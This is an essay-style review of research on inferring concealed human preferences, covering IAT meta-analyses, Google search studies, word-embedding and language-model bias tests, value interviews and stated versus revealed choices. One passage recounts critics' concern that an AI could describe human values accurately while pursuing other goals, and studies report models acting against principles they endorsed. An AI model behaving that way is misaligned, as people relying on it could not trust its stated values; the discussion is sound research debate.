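If two users both call themselves slightly biased, an AI might be able to use their IAT scores to tell which has the stronger associations. This is useful only if the two also behave differently and the AI could not have predicted the difference by asking them more questions. Psychologists have argued about this since 2009 through meta-analyses, which pool results from many studies. The early disagreement was mainly about which results to count, and newer evidence suggests that asking people questions predicts their behaviour much better than timing their responses.

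### Why the early estimates differ

Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test*, pooled 122 reports on topics from consumer preferences to close relationships. IAT scores had an average correlation of 0.274 with people's behaviour, judgements and bodily reactions, compared with 0.361 for self-reports. The two measures together predicted these outcomes better than either did alone. For behaviour towards Black and White people, however, the IAT predicted better than self-reports, with correlations of 0.236 and 0.117. Greenwald and colleagues suggested that people adjust their answers on sensitive topics to make a good impression. If so, the IAT was detecting preferences that people concealed.

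Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting ethnic and racial discrimination*, reviewed the research on race and ethnicity again, adding newer studies. They found an average correlation of only 0.148 for tests comparing Black and White people, and concluded that the IAT "provides little insight into who will discriminate against whom".

Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek, who defend the test, compared the two reviews in *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test* (2015) and traced most of the gap to different rules for including correlations. The 2009 review counted a correlation only if theory or the original researchers gave a reason to expect one. The 2013 review counted any correlation with something that arguably measured discrimination. In one study, for example, people judged a Black person's academic and athletic skills. Both reviews counted the correlation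 between these judgments and an IAT about racial stereotypes of those skills, but only the 2013 review also counted the correlation with an IAT about general liking.

| Correlations between IAT scores and behaviour or judgements | Number | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All those in the 2013 review | 293 | 0.132 |
| Those that appear identically in both reviews | 100 | 0.259 |
| Those in the 2013 review that the 2009 rules exclude | 52 | 0.025 |
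| The 2013 review under the 2009 rules | 195 | 0.177 |
| The same, for Black–White tests only | 131 | 0.204 |

Under the same rules, the two reviews give similar average correlations for race, 0.204 and 0.236. The stricter rules make sense for checking whether the test predicts what it should in theory. But 33 of the disputed correlations concerned how people treated or judged White people, and these averaged about zero. A race IAT score depends as much on reactions to White people as on reactions to Black people, and Greenwald and colleagues acknowledged that no strong theory explains why it should predict only how people treat Black people. The 2013 average includes these failures, so it is the more useful guide for anyone who wants to predict behaviour from the scores.

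Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, in *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (2019), had far more data, from 217 reports and 36,071 people. They expected 90% of correlations in this field to fall between −0.14 and 0.32, a range so wide that they considered any single average misleading. The average was 0.37 in samples with all of these features:

- The researchers had set out to study the link between the test and behaviour.
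- They used the standard IAT, with attributes that were clear opposites, such as fat and thin.
- They compared how people treated two groups, instead of looking at one group alone.
- The test and the behaviour concerned closely matching things.

Samples that scored low on these features averaged 0.02. The first set had only 13 samples and the second only six, so neither figure is precise.

*Specificity and incremental predictive validity of implicit attitudes* shows that an implicit measure can improve predictions when it closely matches the behaviour being predicted. The participants were White Americans who expressed no preference between hair textures typical of Black and White people, but whose IAT scores favoured the textures typical of White people. These scores helped predict how much they supported a Black woman who had sued a company for requiring her to change her hairstyle to keep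 a job offer, and their stated judgements about hair did not explain the link. But their support was itself a stated opinion, so an AI could have learned it by asking about the lawsuit.

When Kurdi and colleagues used implicit and explicit measures together to predict behaviour, the implicit ones had a weight of 0.14 and the explicit ones 0.11. So if two people give the same self-report, the one who scores a standard deviation higher on the implicit test should show about 0.14 standard deviations more bias in behaviour. They called these weights tentative because few of the studies had reported how reliable their measures were, and the missing values had to be estimated.

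Kurdi and colleagues also tested whether implicit measures are better at predicting behaviour that people cannot easily control, which matters for hidden preferences. Many theories imply that they should be, because they hold that quick, automatic reactions guide what people do without thinking, such as how far away they sit from someone, while considered opinions guide deliberate choices. They found that the measures predicted controllable and uncontrollable behaviour about equally well.

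### What newer and larger studies found

Phipps, Hagger and Hamilton (2025) pooled 1,108 studies in *Relative effects of implicit and explicit attitudes on behavior*, by far the largest of these reviews. After correcting for bias in the published results, they found that implicit and explicit attitudes each had a small effect on behaviour that the other did not account for, and that the effect of explicit attitudes was larger.

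They also checked whether implicit attitudes mattered more under particular conditions, such as when people had little control over the behaviour or worried about how they would look, and found few systematic differences. This counts against the 2009 explanation that the test predicts behaviour best when people have something to hide. The results still varied a good deal for reasons they could not identify, so implicit measures may work better under conditions nobody has found yet.

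Researchers may also have been using the wrong test. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* (Axt, Buttrick and Feng, 2023) compared four tests using data from more than 100,000 people and 250 outcomes. The single-category IAT, which measures associations with one group instead of comparing two, predicted best and added the most to what other measures predicted. The other tests seem to have predicted less well because they also measured associations with the group that doesn't face stigma. This fits the finding that race IATs don't predict how people treat White people.

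The most informative single study is an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a test together. In *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes*, Axt, Connor and colleagues (2026) gave 2,114 White Americans indirect tests, questionnaires and laboratory tasks that measure discrimination. The team included Gregory Mitchell and Philip Tetlock, two of the critics behind the 2013 review. Self-report explained about 45% of the variance in discrimination, and the indirect tests explained about another 2.5%.

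### How the 2026 model works

These percentages come from a model with latent variables, which are quantities that researchers cannot observe but estimate from what several measures have in common. For example, a pupil's result on a maths test reflects ability, luck and the particular questions, so what four results have in common is a better guide to ability than any one of them.

Axt and colleagues estimated an implicit attitude from four indirect tests, an explicit attitude from the questionnaires, and a tendency to discriminate from four behavioural tasks. They then estimated how well the two attitudes predict that tendency. In the published model, the two attitudes correlate at 0.41, and the implicit attitude predicts the tendency to discriminate with a weight of 0.16.

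Researchers use such models because a simpler analysis can make it look as if a test has found something hidden when it hasn't. Suppose everyone has just one attitude, which correlates with some behaviour at 0.50. This attitude accounts for three quarters of the variance in questionnaire scores and a fifth of the variance in IAT scores. The questionnaire alone would explain 18.8% of the variance in behaviour. Adding the IAT would raise this to 19.1%, so the IAT would have incremental validity even though nobody in this example has a hidden attitude. The increase occurs because a second noisy measurement of the same attitude cancels out a little of the error in the first.

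The model's percentages describe how well error-free attitudes would predict an error-free tendency to discriminate. Nobody can observe such attitudes or tendencies, and Axt and colleagues found that their behavioural tasks were not very reliable. The raw correlations between the race IAT and the four tasks were only 0.03, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.11, so the IAT explained at most 2% of the variance in any task. Self-report would also explain much less than 45% of the variance in a real task. For example, if a task correlated at 0.40 with the underlying tendency, a perfect measure of the explicit attitude would explain about 7% of its variance.

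### A dispute about the two IATs

Schimmack, whose earlier critique of the IAT concerned method variance, argues that even the 2026 model gives too much support to the idea of a separate implicit attitude. In *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?*, Schimmack points out that two of the four indirect tests contribute little to the estimated implicit attitude. Evaluative priming loads at 0.08, which means that less than 1% of its variance reflects what the tests share. The affect misattribution procedure, in which people rate an unfamiliar symbol just after seeing a face, loads at 0.25. The estimate therefore comes mostly from the standard IAT and the single-category IAT, which use almost the same procedure.

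The model assumes that these two IATs share no method variance, so they agree only because both measure the implicit attitude. In *Willful Incompetence* (2025), Schimmack argues that if the IATs measured bias better than the affect misattribution procedure, they should predict discrimination better. The standard IAT does not, since the affect misattribution procedure's correlations with the same four tasks were 0.06, 0.19, 0.04 and 0.12.

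Schimmack then fitted other models to the data. One assumed that a single attitude influenced all 12 measures, and it fitted very well once Schimmack allowed three pairs of similar measures to correlate for reasons other than that attitude. Another assumed that the IAT and the affect misattribution procedure were equally valid. In that model, the implicit and explicit attitudes correlated at 0.74 instead of 0.41, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.56 to 0.92.

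The first model's good fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because Schimmack chose the three extra links after seeing where a simpler version fitted badly. The interval in the second model also excludes 1, so even on those assumptions the two attitudes are not identical. But the objection about the two IATs is sound, and Schimmack reports that the published model cannot be estimated if the two tests are allowed to share method variance. The more the two attitudes overlap, the less an IAT can add to a questionnaire, so Schimmack's criticism makes the case for using IAT scores weaker than the 2.5% suggests.

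The collaborators did not settle on one interpretation of their results. Optimistically, the study "could be viewed as encouraging", because indirect tests were related to discrimination and explained some variance that self-report did not, even in a project that critics helped design. The estimates also held up when the team repeated the analysis with many reasonable choices of method. The pessimistic interpretation is easier to defend if the aim is prediction, because self-report explained about 18 times as much variance as the tests added.

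We should be careful about that comparison for two reasons. First, people can control both their answers to a questionnaire and their behaviour in a laboratory, so someone who hides a prejudice may hide it in both, which makes self-report look more accurate than it is. Second, there was some evidence that the indirect tests did better among people with little motivation to control their prejudice or with weaker executive function (the ability to hold back impulses and direct attention), as theories of automatic bias predict. The collaborators agreed that the next step is to study organisations where people must answer for their decisions.

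### Does changing the score change what people do?

A correlation does not show that an implicit association causes behaviour. A man's upbringing in a segregated town may give him both a high IAT score and a habit of avoiding Black neighbours, in which case lowering his score would not change the habit. Experiments that try to change people's scores are a better test.

*A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. Because the studies compared many different procedures, it used a network meta-analysis, which can rank two procedures that no study compared directly if each has been compared with a third. Scores on implicit measures changed most when people were trained to pair concepts, given a goal or mentally tired with another task. Threatening people or altering their mood changed scores least.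 Most effects were below 0.30 standard deviations, and most studies tested only for short-term changes after a single session.

The procedures generally produced trivial changes in behaviour. Forscher and colleagues also tested for mediation, in which a procedure changes behaviour by changing scores, and found none.

This is evidence against a strong causal link, but it cannot rule out a weak one. Suppose the link between scores and behaviour is entirely causal, with a strength of 0.15. A procedure that lowers scores by 0.30 standard deviations would then change behaviour by 0.045 standard deviations (0.30 × 0.15), and a single experiment would need more than 15,000 people to have a good chance of detecting that change. Some procedures may also change how people perform on the test without changing their associations. A contributor to Brains Blog's *What can we learn from the Implicit Association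 Test?* says that network meta-analysis was new to this field and relatively untested.

Research on explicit attitudes has found clearer effects. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, report that experiments which produce medium-sized changes in people's stated attitudes and intentions also produce small changes in behaviour, which the changes in attitudes and intentions at least partly explain. This is a reason for an AI to start with stated attitudes when inferring which of a person's attitudes guide their actions.

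### Can small effects matter?

Greenwald and colleagues argue that even weak correlations can have large effects on a society, because discrimination affects many people and can affect the same person repeatedly. They illustrate the first point with figures from New York, where police in the 1990s stopped a larger share of Black residents than White residents. They suppose that officers' IAT scores correlate with this disparity at 0.148, the average from the 2013 review. On that assumption, if every officer scored one standard deviation below the mean instead of one above it, the difference between Black and White stops would shrink by 9,976 a year, or 5.7% of all stops.

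The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the scores cause the stops, and nobody had tested these officers. It also uses a change of two standard deviations. A change of 0.30 standard deviations, which is more than most procedures in Forscher and colleagues' review achieved, would reduce the difference by about 1,500 stops, or less than 1% of the total.

In their second calculation, an employee needs a favourable result in each of 25 appraisals, and the chance of getting one is 99% for men and 98% for women. In any one appraisal, the correlation between the employee's sex and the result is only 0.041. After all 25, however, 78% of the men (0.99²⁵) and only 60% of the women (0.98²⁵) have had nothing but favourable results. This shows that small amounts of unfair treatment can add up, but the calculation doesn't include any correlation between an appraiser's IAT score and the result. The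 women would be equally disadvantaged if the appraisers were openly prejudiced, or if the appraisal form favoured men.

The same correlation that looks important for a city is of very little use for judging one officer. Imagine 1,000 officers whose scores correlate with biased stops at 0.148. If a police chief disciplined the 500 with the higher scores, about 274 of them would be in the more biased half of the force and 226 would not.

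A government studying discrimination across a city could average out such errors, though it might not need an implicit measure. The psychologists Olivier Corneille and Bertram Gawronski argue that averaged self-reports show similar patterns across populations and often predict better than implicit measures (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025, *Self-report measures outperform implicit tools in assessing thoughts and feelings*). An AI trying to learn what one user wants cannot average across a population.

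### How much would an AI gain?

An AI could use a user's answers about her attitudes to predict whether she will be in the upper half of people on some behaviour. The table shows estimates of how often a prediction that someone will be in the upper half would be right, with and without an implicit measure. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time. The estimates assume that all scores follow a bell curve, and the first two rows also assume a typical correlation of 0.25 between the IAT and self-report.

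| Evidence | After asking | After asking and testing |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 review, all topics | 62% | 63% |
| 2009 review, behaviour towards Black and White people | 54% | 58% |
| Speeding by drivers | 68% | 69% |
| 2026 collaboration, with measurement error removed | 73% | 74% |

The figures for speeding come from *Testing the effects of explicit and implicit bidimensional attitudes*, in which self-reported attitudes explained 28% of the variance in how much people sped, and adding implicit measures raised this to 33%. The largest gain in the table, four percentage points, comes from the oldest evidence on race. That gain depends on self-report predicting behaviour very poorly, which the 2026 collaboration did not find. The gain in the last row is roughly an upper limit, because a real user's scores would contain a lot of error.

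Asking people what they intend to do would probably improve predictions more than giving them an IAT. Across several hundred studies, mostly not about prejudice, Conner and Norman found that people's attitudes towards doing something correlated with their later behaviour at 0.30, and their stated intentions at 0.42. An AI that asked "Do you plan to do this?" as well as "Do you think this is good?" could therefore explain about 19% of the variance in behaviour instead of 9%. The extra question takes a few seconds, whereas an IAT takes 190 trials. The comparison of predictive power is rough, because these studies covered different behaviours from those in the IAT research.

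The 2009 review found that the IAT and self-report both predicted behaviour better when they agreed more closely with each other. The IAT is therefore less useful when people's words and associations conflict, although an AI would need it most in those cases because it would have the most reason to doubt what people say.

All of these studies compared implicit measures with questionnaires. No one in this debate has tested whether adding an IAT score would improve a prediction made from a year of someone's messages to an assistant.

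## How much of what people conceal can be learned from text?

People fill in questionnaires knowing that a stranger will read their answers, but most writing is less guarded. A man who denies caring about status may have sent a gloating email when a rival lost a title, and his sister may have complained about him in a group chat. An AI trained on such writing might learn things about people that they would not tell a pollster. That possibility weakens the second premise of the case against learning values from text alone, which is that nobody can learn from text how what people want differs from what they say they want.

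### What people type into a search box

People write search queries for their own use and usually alone, so they have little reason to make a good impression. In *The cost of racial animus on a black candidate*, Stephens-Davidowitz (2014) used Google searches to estimate how many votes Barack Obama lost to racial prejudice. He measured prejudice in each area of the United States by the share of searches from 2004 to 2007 that contained a particular racial slur. About a quarter of these searches also contained the word "jokes". He left out later years so that dislike of Obama himself could not explain the searches.

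Stephens-Davidowitz then compared Obama's share of the vote in each area with that of John Kerry, the white Democrat who ran in 2004. Obama did worse than Kerry's results would predict in places where people searched for the slur more often. Stephens-Davidowitz estimated that prejudice reduced Obama's share of the national vote by 4.2 percentage points in 2008 and 4.0 in 2012, which is 1.5 to 3 times the estimates based on surveys.

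In *Study*, an article in The New Republic, a critic objected that Democrats had been losing ground in the South and Appalachia since long before Obama. Many liberal candidates would therefore have done badly in these regions, which are also where such searches are most common. Stephens-Davidowitz had checked for a general turn against Democrats and found that areas with more of these searches had not moved away from the party's House candidates over the same period. Polls also suggested that Hillary Clinton would not have lost votes in a similar way. Obama therefore probably did lose votes to prejudice that surveys failed to explain, but the exact figure depends on how well the analysis separates prejudice from older regional trends.

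A single search shows very little. The most common search containing the word "God" was for *God of War*, a video game. Even so, the share of searches containing "God" explains 65% of the variation in belief in God between states, because irrelevant searches largely cancel out when researchers average over millions of searches.

In *Millions of closeted gay men*, Stephens-Davidowitz used a similar comparison to estimate how many gay men conceal their sexuality. Fewer men in less tolerant states tell pollsters or social media sites that they are gay, but about 5% of pornography searches in every state have gay male themes. Stephens-Davidowitz concluded that about 5% of American men are mainly attracted to men, and that many of those in less tolerant states conceal it. This method gives a rough estimate of how many men in a state hide their preference, but it can't identify them.

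A man's search history might reveal a preference without showing whether he hides it from other people or from himself. In a newspaper article, Stephens-Davidowitz (2017) points out that people lie to themselves as well as to surveys. Search histories are also private, whereas language models learn mostly from published text, so searches might reveal a good deal that developers never use in training.

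### Associations in ordinary writing

Published text also contains associations that few of its writers would state outright. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016; published in *Science* in 2017) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test, a counterpart of the IAT for text.

A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, which a program computes from the words that tend to appear nearby. Words used in similar ways get similar lists. Researchers measure the similarity of two words by the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Caliskan and colleagues used embeddings with 300 numbers per word, based on 840 billion words of web text.

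To compare flowers with insects, they first give each word w a score s(w):

s(w) = (average cosine of w with pleasant words) − (average cosine of w with unpleasant words)

The effect size, d, is then:

d = (average s of flowers − average s of insects) / (standard deviation of s across all the flowers and insects)

With two flowers and two insects, and invented numbers, the scores might be:

| Word | Similarity to pleasant words | Similarity to unpleasant words | s |
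|---|---|---|---|
| rose | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| tulip | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| moth | 0.15 | 0.25 | −0.10 |
| wasp | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.20 |

The flowers average 0.15 and the insects −0.15, a difference of 0.30. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.158, so d is about 1.9, close to the maximum of 2. To check whether such a result could be due to chance, researchers regroup the words and see how often the difference is as large. Four words can be split between the two groups in only six ways, so this example would be weak evidence. With eight words in each group, there are 12,870 ways.

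Caliskan and colleagues found the same patterns in text that psychologists had found with the IAT. Names of flowers were closer to pleasant words than names of insects were, and names typical of White Americans were closer to pleasant words than names typical of Black Americans were. Female names were closer to words about family and male names to words about careers, with an effect size of 1.81. The effect size among people who took an IAT was 0.72, but the two numbers are not comparable because the first describes differences between words and the second describes differences between people.

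Such associations do not necessarily reflect anyone's preferences. When Caliskan and colleagues measured how strongly the names of 50 occupations were associated with women, the results correlated at 0.90 with the actual share of women in those jobs. A program that links "nurse" with "woman" may have learned that most nurses are women. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) adds that the test mixes explicit and implicit bias. Some of the text comes from openly prejudiced people, so the score does not isolate what others conceal.

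### Models trained to give unbiased answers

Developers now fine-tune language models to avoid prejudiced answers, which makes the models a little like people who have learned what not to say. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether biased associations survive this training. GPT-4 looked almost unbiased on ordinary tests. For example, when a question about members of two groups left out the information needed to answer it, GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time.

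Bai and colleagues then gave eight models lists of words and asked them to write one of two group labels after each word. To get the bias score, they took the share of each label's words that fit the stereotype, added the two shares, and subtracted 1. Suppose a list has seven words about weddings and seven about offices. If a model writes "Julia" after six wedding words and two office words, and "Ben" after the rest, the score is 6/8 + 5/6 − 1, or about 0.58. A score of 0 is balanced and 1 is completely stereotyped. In one example, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight positive words and "black" after all eight negative ones. Across the eight models, the study found bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested.

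The models also made biased decisions when they had to compare two people. After writing profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, GPT-4 was more likely to suggest that Julia lead a workshop on weddings and that Ben lead one on management. It showed less bias when it considered one person at a time. When Bai and colleagues put the word-association and decision tasks in a single prompt, each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. This link may be weaker in practice, because the decisions closely matched the word lists and GPT-4 could see its earlier answers.

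The word test may not detect anything hidden. Someone asked whether "black" or "white" goes with "painful" would naturally guess that the questioner wants the familiar association. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), the researcher gave ChatGPT one of Bai and colleagues' prompts and then asked, "could you be wrong?" ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its list, and its reply suggested that it had treated the prompt as a request for stereotypes. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some of the bias shrinks when models reason before answering.

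On either interpretation, the models have learned from text about associations that many people would be embarrassed to express. That counts against the second premise. It also means a model's answers about human values depend on how a developer asks.

Two studies of language models' own preferences show how large this dependence can be. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models about general principles and then about particular cases. For example, they asked whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, then described a nurse walking into a room and asked the model to refer to the nurse as "she" or "he". The models often departed from the principles they had endorsed, but in the nurse case they had to choose one of the two pronouns and could not give a neutral answer.

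*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it matters to restrict the answers a model can give. 24 models ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, by comparing them in pairs, and a second ranking was inferred from their choices in 3,000 dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the two rankings correlated at about 0.2 when the model had to pick a side every time, and at about 0.7 when it could answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons. When models could also give these answers in the dilemmas, many did so nearly every time, and the correlation fell to around zero or below because few firm choices remained.

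A thirty-year-old who has never thought about burial or cremation may have no settled preference between them. If pressed for an answer, they may give one that conflicts with their choices.

### Knowing what people value

When GPT-4 appeared in 2023, some people argued that it had largely solved the problem of specifying human values for a machine, which had long worried researchers. In a well-known thought experiment, someone wishes for their mother to be far from a burning building, and a genie grants the wish by hurling her out of it. GPT-4 would not make this mistake. It could distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an ordinary person, and anyone could get its answer by asking. Supporters of the argument claimed only that developers could now give a machine a usable description of good outcomes, not that GPT-4 cared about them.

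Critics replied that they had always expected advanced AI to predict what people approve of. They thought the hard part was getting a system to act on human values, since it could describe those values perfectly while pursuing something else. One critic compared asking GPT-4 what is good to dialling a random number and asking whoever answers, which is also easy to program but does not make a powerful machine safe. Supporters answered that a language model has far more context than a stranger, and that developers can build the model into the system that makes the decisions.

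The two sides disagree mainly about how much this knowledge helps, so the critics' reply gives little support to the second premise. If an AI knows what people value but doesn't act on it, more data about their values will not automatically change how it acts. But the supporters' argument also shows less than it may seem to, because an ordinary person's judgement is a low standard for hidden preferences. Almost nobody would guess that an employee who asked for a promotion hopes to be passed over, even though almost anyone would know not to throw somebody's mother out of a building.

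Predicting what people do is a harder test than giving sensible moral verdicts. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a language model they had fine-tuned on written records of psychology experiments in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. In nearly all the experiments, Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training data more accurately than the mathematical models psychologists had designed for those tasks. However, Centaur was fine-tuned on records of people's choices, so its success does not show that their ordinary writing is enough to predict what they do.

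In a 2024 project, Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a language model transcripts of two-hour interviews in which about 1,000 Americans described themselves, and had it answer survey questions as each person would. The model matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. This is good evidence that text from one person can predict a great deal about that person. But the model was tested only on survey answers, so it could do very well while missing everything people conceal in surveys.

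### Letting people answer without giving themselves away

Survey researchers can learn about concealed preferences from words alone. One method, randomized response, uses chance to protect each person who answers. Suppose a company wants to know how many of its 1,000 employees secretly plan to leave within a year. Each employee tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 600 people say "yes", about 500 of them did so because their coin landed heads. The other 100 are among the roughly 500 who answered truthfully, so about 20% of employees plan to leave.

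The company learns much less about any one employee. The 600 who said "yes" include all of the roughly 200 who plan to leave, so a particular "yes" has only a one in three chance of coming from one of them. The protection also widens the estimate's margin of error to about 6 percentage points either way, compared with 2.5 if everyone simply told the truth.

A list experiment achieves something similar without a coin. Half the employees see three harmless statements, such as "I cycle to work", and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same three plus "I plan to leave within a year". If the first group averages 1.40 and the second 1.60, about 20% of the second group plan to leave. The company can tell what an employee in the second group plans only if she reports four, which means she plans to leave, or zero, which means she plans to stay.

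*The Size of the LGBT Population and the Magnitude of Antigay Sentiment* used a method of this kind and found that direct questions substantially underestimate both the number of LGBT people and the extent of hostility towards them. People evidently hid both even from researchers who promised them privacy.

These methods work only for preferences that people know they have. A man who sincerely denies caring about status would still say "no" when his coin toss required a truthful answer. A preference that people can't articulate will also be missed unless the researcher happens to find the right words for it when writing the question.

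### Interviews that start from past choices

A good interviewer can help people put their values into words, and language models can now conduct interviews cheaply. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about how an AI should respond to difficult requests, such as a request for advice about abortion. If someone offered a slogan, the chatbot asked about an important choice the person had made and what they had focused on while making it.

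The chatbot turned the answers into a "values card", a short list of things the person attends to because they matter in themselves. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation, but only the quiet would go on the card. Participants then judged which of two values was wiser in a given situation. Values held by people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest.

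About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and many said they understood better what mattered to them afterward. This suggests interviews can help people express preferences they struggle to put into words. But approval is weak evidence that a card is accurate, since people in the choice-blindness experiments also defended opinions they had never expressed. A fluent chatbot could suggest an attractive value that someone then accepts as their own. A better test would be whether the cards predict what people later choose.

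The philosopher Travis LaCroix (2022) argues in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* that a machine cannot be reliably aligned with human values without language. He compares a person using an AI to a homeowner who hires an estate agent. Such arrangements go wrong because one side lacks information that the other has. More complicated information requires a richer means of communication, and LaCroix argues that only language is rich enough to convey something as complicated as human values.

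One objection is that a future device could read a person's values directly from the brain. LaCroix replies that, according to one theory, people think in a mental language whose parts combine much as words do, so the device would still be receiving language. Not everyone accepts that theory, and the woman's dislike of her haircut may not have the structure of a sentence. Even if the theory is right, language could be necessary without being sufficient, so people who want to add brain recordings to text can accept LaCroix's whole argument.

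### From people in general to one person

Most of the successes described here concern groups, and knowing how common a secret is does not show who has it. If an AI knows only that 20% of employees are secretly planning to leave, its best guess about any employee is that they plan to stay, and this guess is wrong for everyone in that 20%.

General knowledge becomes more useful when the AI also has something the person wrote. Suppose the AI has learned that employees who plan to leave are twice as likely as others to stop asking about next year's projects. If one employee has stopped asking, the probability that he plans to leave rises from, say, 20% to 33%. Several independent signs of this strength could make the AI fairly confident, and three would raise the probability to 67%.

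The number of signs a hidden preference leaves in text probably depends on why it is hidden. An employee who secretly wants to leave, and knows that his manager reads his messages, can keep asking about next year's projects. A man who sincerely denies caring about status doesn't think he has anything to hide, so he has no reason to be so careful, and his emails may mention other people's job titles far more often than he realises. Text may therefore reveal some preferences that people sincerely deny better than those they deliberately conceal, although a model could misread the man's emails just as his friends could misread his choice of jobs.

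Researchers could test this with volunteers who share a year of their messages. A model would predict from the messages which volunteers will resign, or which will take a grander title over a higher salary. The researchers would then compare its predictions with what the volunteers had said they would do. If the model did better for people whose statements turned out to be wrong, it would have recovered from text something those people had left out of their answers.

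## Do people's choices tell an AI more than their words?

An AI could learn about a person from their choices as well as their writing. Choices are much cheaper to record than brain activity, and economists have long trusted them more than words because people bear the consequences of what they choose. If a few choices supplied what text leaves out, the case for using brain data would be much weaker.

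### Thirteen choices against a written instruction

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared the two kinds of evidence directly. They had 267 American adults choose between two lotteries 13 times, then write an instruction telling an AI agent how to choose lotteries for them. Participants could look back at their choices while writing and had to spend at least a minute on the instruction. They then made 13 new, similar choices, which two agents tried to predict. Both agents ran on the language model Claude Opus 4.5, but one saw only the person's first 13 choices and the other saw only the instruction. The agents' predictions could determine participants' bonuses, so people had a reason to choose honestly and write carefully.

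The agent given the person's choices predicted correctly 74% of the time, and the agent given the instruction did so 71% of the time. The difference is statistically reliable but small, about two extra correct predictions for every five people. An agent given no information about the person was right 65% of the time, so the instruction improved accuracy by six percentage points and the choices by nine. A standard economic model of risk-taking, fitted to the same choices, scored 75%, so the language model probably missed little of the useful information in them.

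Two choices were enough to match the instruction if they were among the harder, more informative ones. Two easy choices, in which one lottery was clearly better, raised accuracy only to 68%.

To find out why the participants' instructions fell short, Ellis and Huang had Claude write instructions for each person, based on that person's first 13 choices. An agent that read Claude's version was right 73% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from the result for the choices themselves. Words could therefore convey nearly everything in the choices that was useful for prediction. The participants had the same choices in front of them but didn't get this information into their instructions, which averaged 239 characters to Claude's 1,546. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, its instructions were no better than people's, though it predicted well from Claude's, so language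 models also differ in how well they describe a person's tastes.

This result bears on the claim that nobody can recover hidden preferences from text. Text did worse here because of what people wrote, not because words cannot describe a taste for risk. But the result does not show that text alone is enough, since Claude needed to see the choices before it could describe them. It suggests an easy way to handle preferences people struggle to put into words: an AI could watch a few choices and draft a description for the person to correct. Developers would still need to test the description on new choices, because people in the choice-blindness experiments often accepted answers they had never given.

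Choices helped most with people who depart from the standard theory of rational choice. Suppose a woman prefers a guaranteed $30 to an 80% chance of $40, and is then offered a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $40. Both chances are a quarter of what they were, so the theory implies she should still choose the $30, but many people switch. Among participants who showed no such inconsistencies, the agent that read the instruction and the agent that saw the choices did about equally well. Each inconsistency lowered the first agent's accuracy by 4.1 points and the second's by 2.6. People may find it especially hard to describe a preference that changes when one option is certain.

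Choices worked better than the instruction for 46% of participants, worse for 28%, and equally well for the rest. Ellis and Huang also asked people which agent should decide for them. Among those for whom one agent did better, 56% picked it, which is not significantly better than guessing. People may know more than this suggests, because each agent made only 13 predictions per person, so luck must have decided many of the comparisons. The participants also had no reason to hide their taste in lotteries, so the experiment provides little evidence about concealed or disowned preferences.

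### What people say they would pay

In Ellis and Huang's experiment, both the choices and the instructions could affect what people earned. Most of what people write about their wants has no such consequences. Economists use "hypothetical bias" to mean the difference between people's answers when nothing depends on them and when something does.

*Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) combined 77 studies and found that people overstated what they would pay by 21% on average. The bias seems larger for public goods such as environmental protection. *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (Fitzgerald, 2026) cites meta-analyses that put the overstatement between 35% and 200%. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* used 462 results from 87 studies and found that people say they would pay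 about twice as much as they actually do.

An AI could not correct for this by lowering every value people state, because the direction of the error varies between fields, as Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues note in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*. In transport research, for example, estimates of the value of saving travel time are usually lower when they come from surveys than from real journeys. Researchers can reduce the bias by having people swear to answer honestly or rate how certain they are.

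Schmidt and Bijmolt found that estimating what people would pay from their hypothetical choices between products overstated real payments by about 10 percentage points more than simply asking them for a price. Many marketing researchers had expected the choice method to work better, since it resembles shopping. Asking for a choice does not in itself make an answer more accurate, and the same caution applies to the choices that raters make in RLHF.

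Some recent studies have found no average difference between hypothetical and real choices. Fitzgerald argues that these studies leave out a kind of bias that matters in most modern experiments. Suppose shoppers say they would pay £4 for a bag of coffee and do pay £4. They also say they would pay £1 more for a sustainability label, but they pay only 20p more in the shop. A study of the plain coffee would find no bias, but an AI that trusted the shoppers' answers would overestimate the label's value fivefold. Fitzgerald reanalysed three experiments and found that the two kinds of bias often differed, sometimes in direction.

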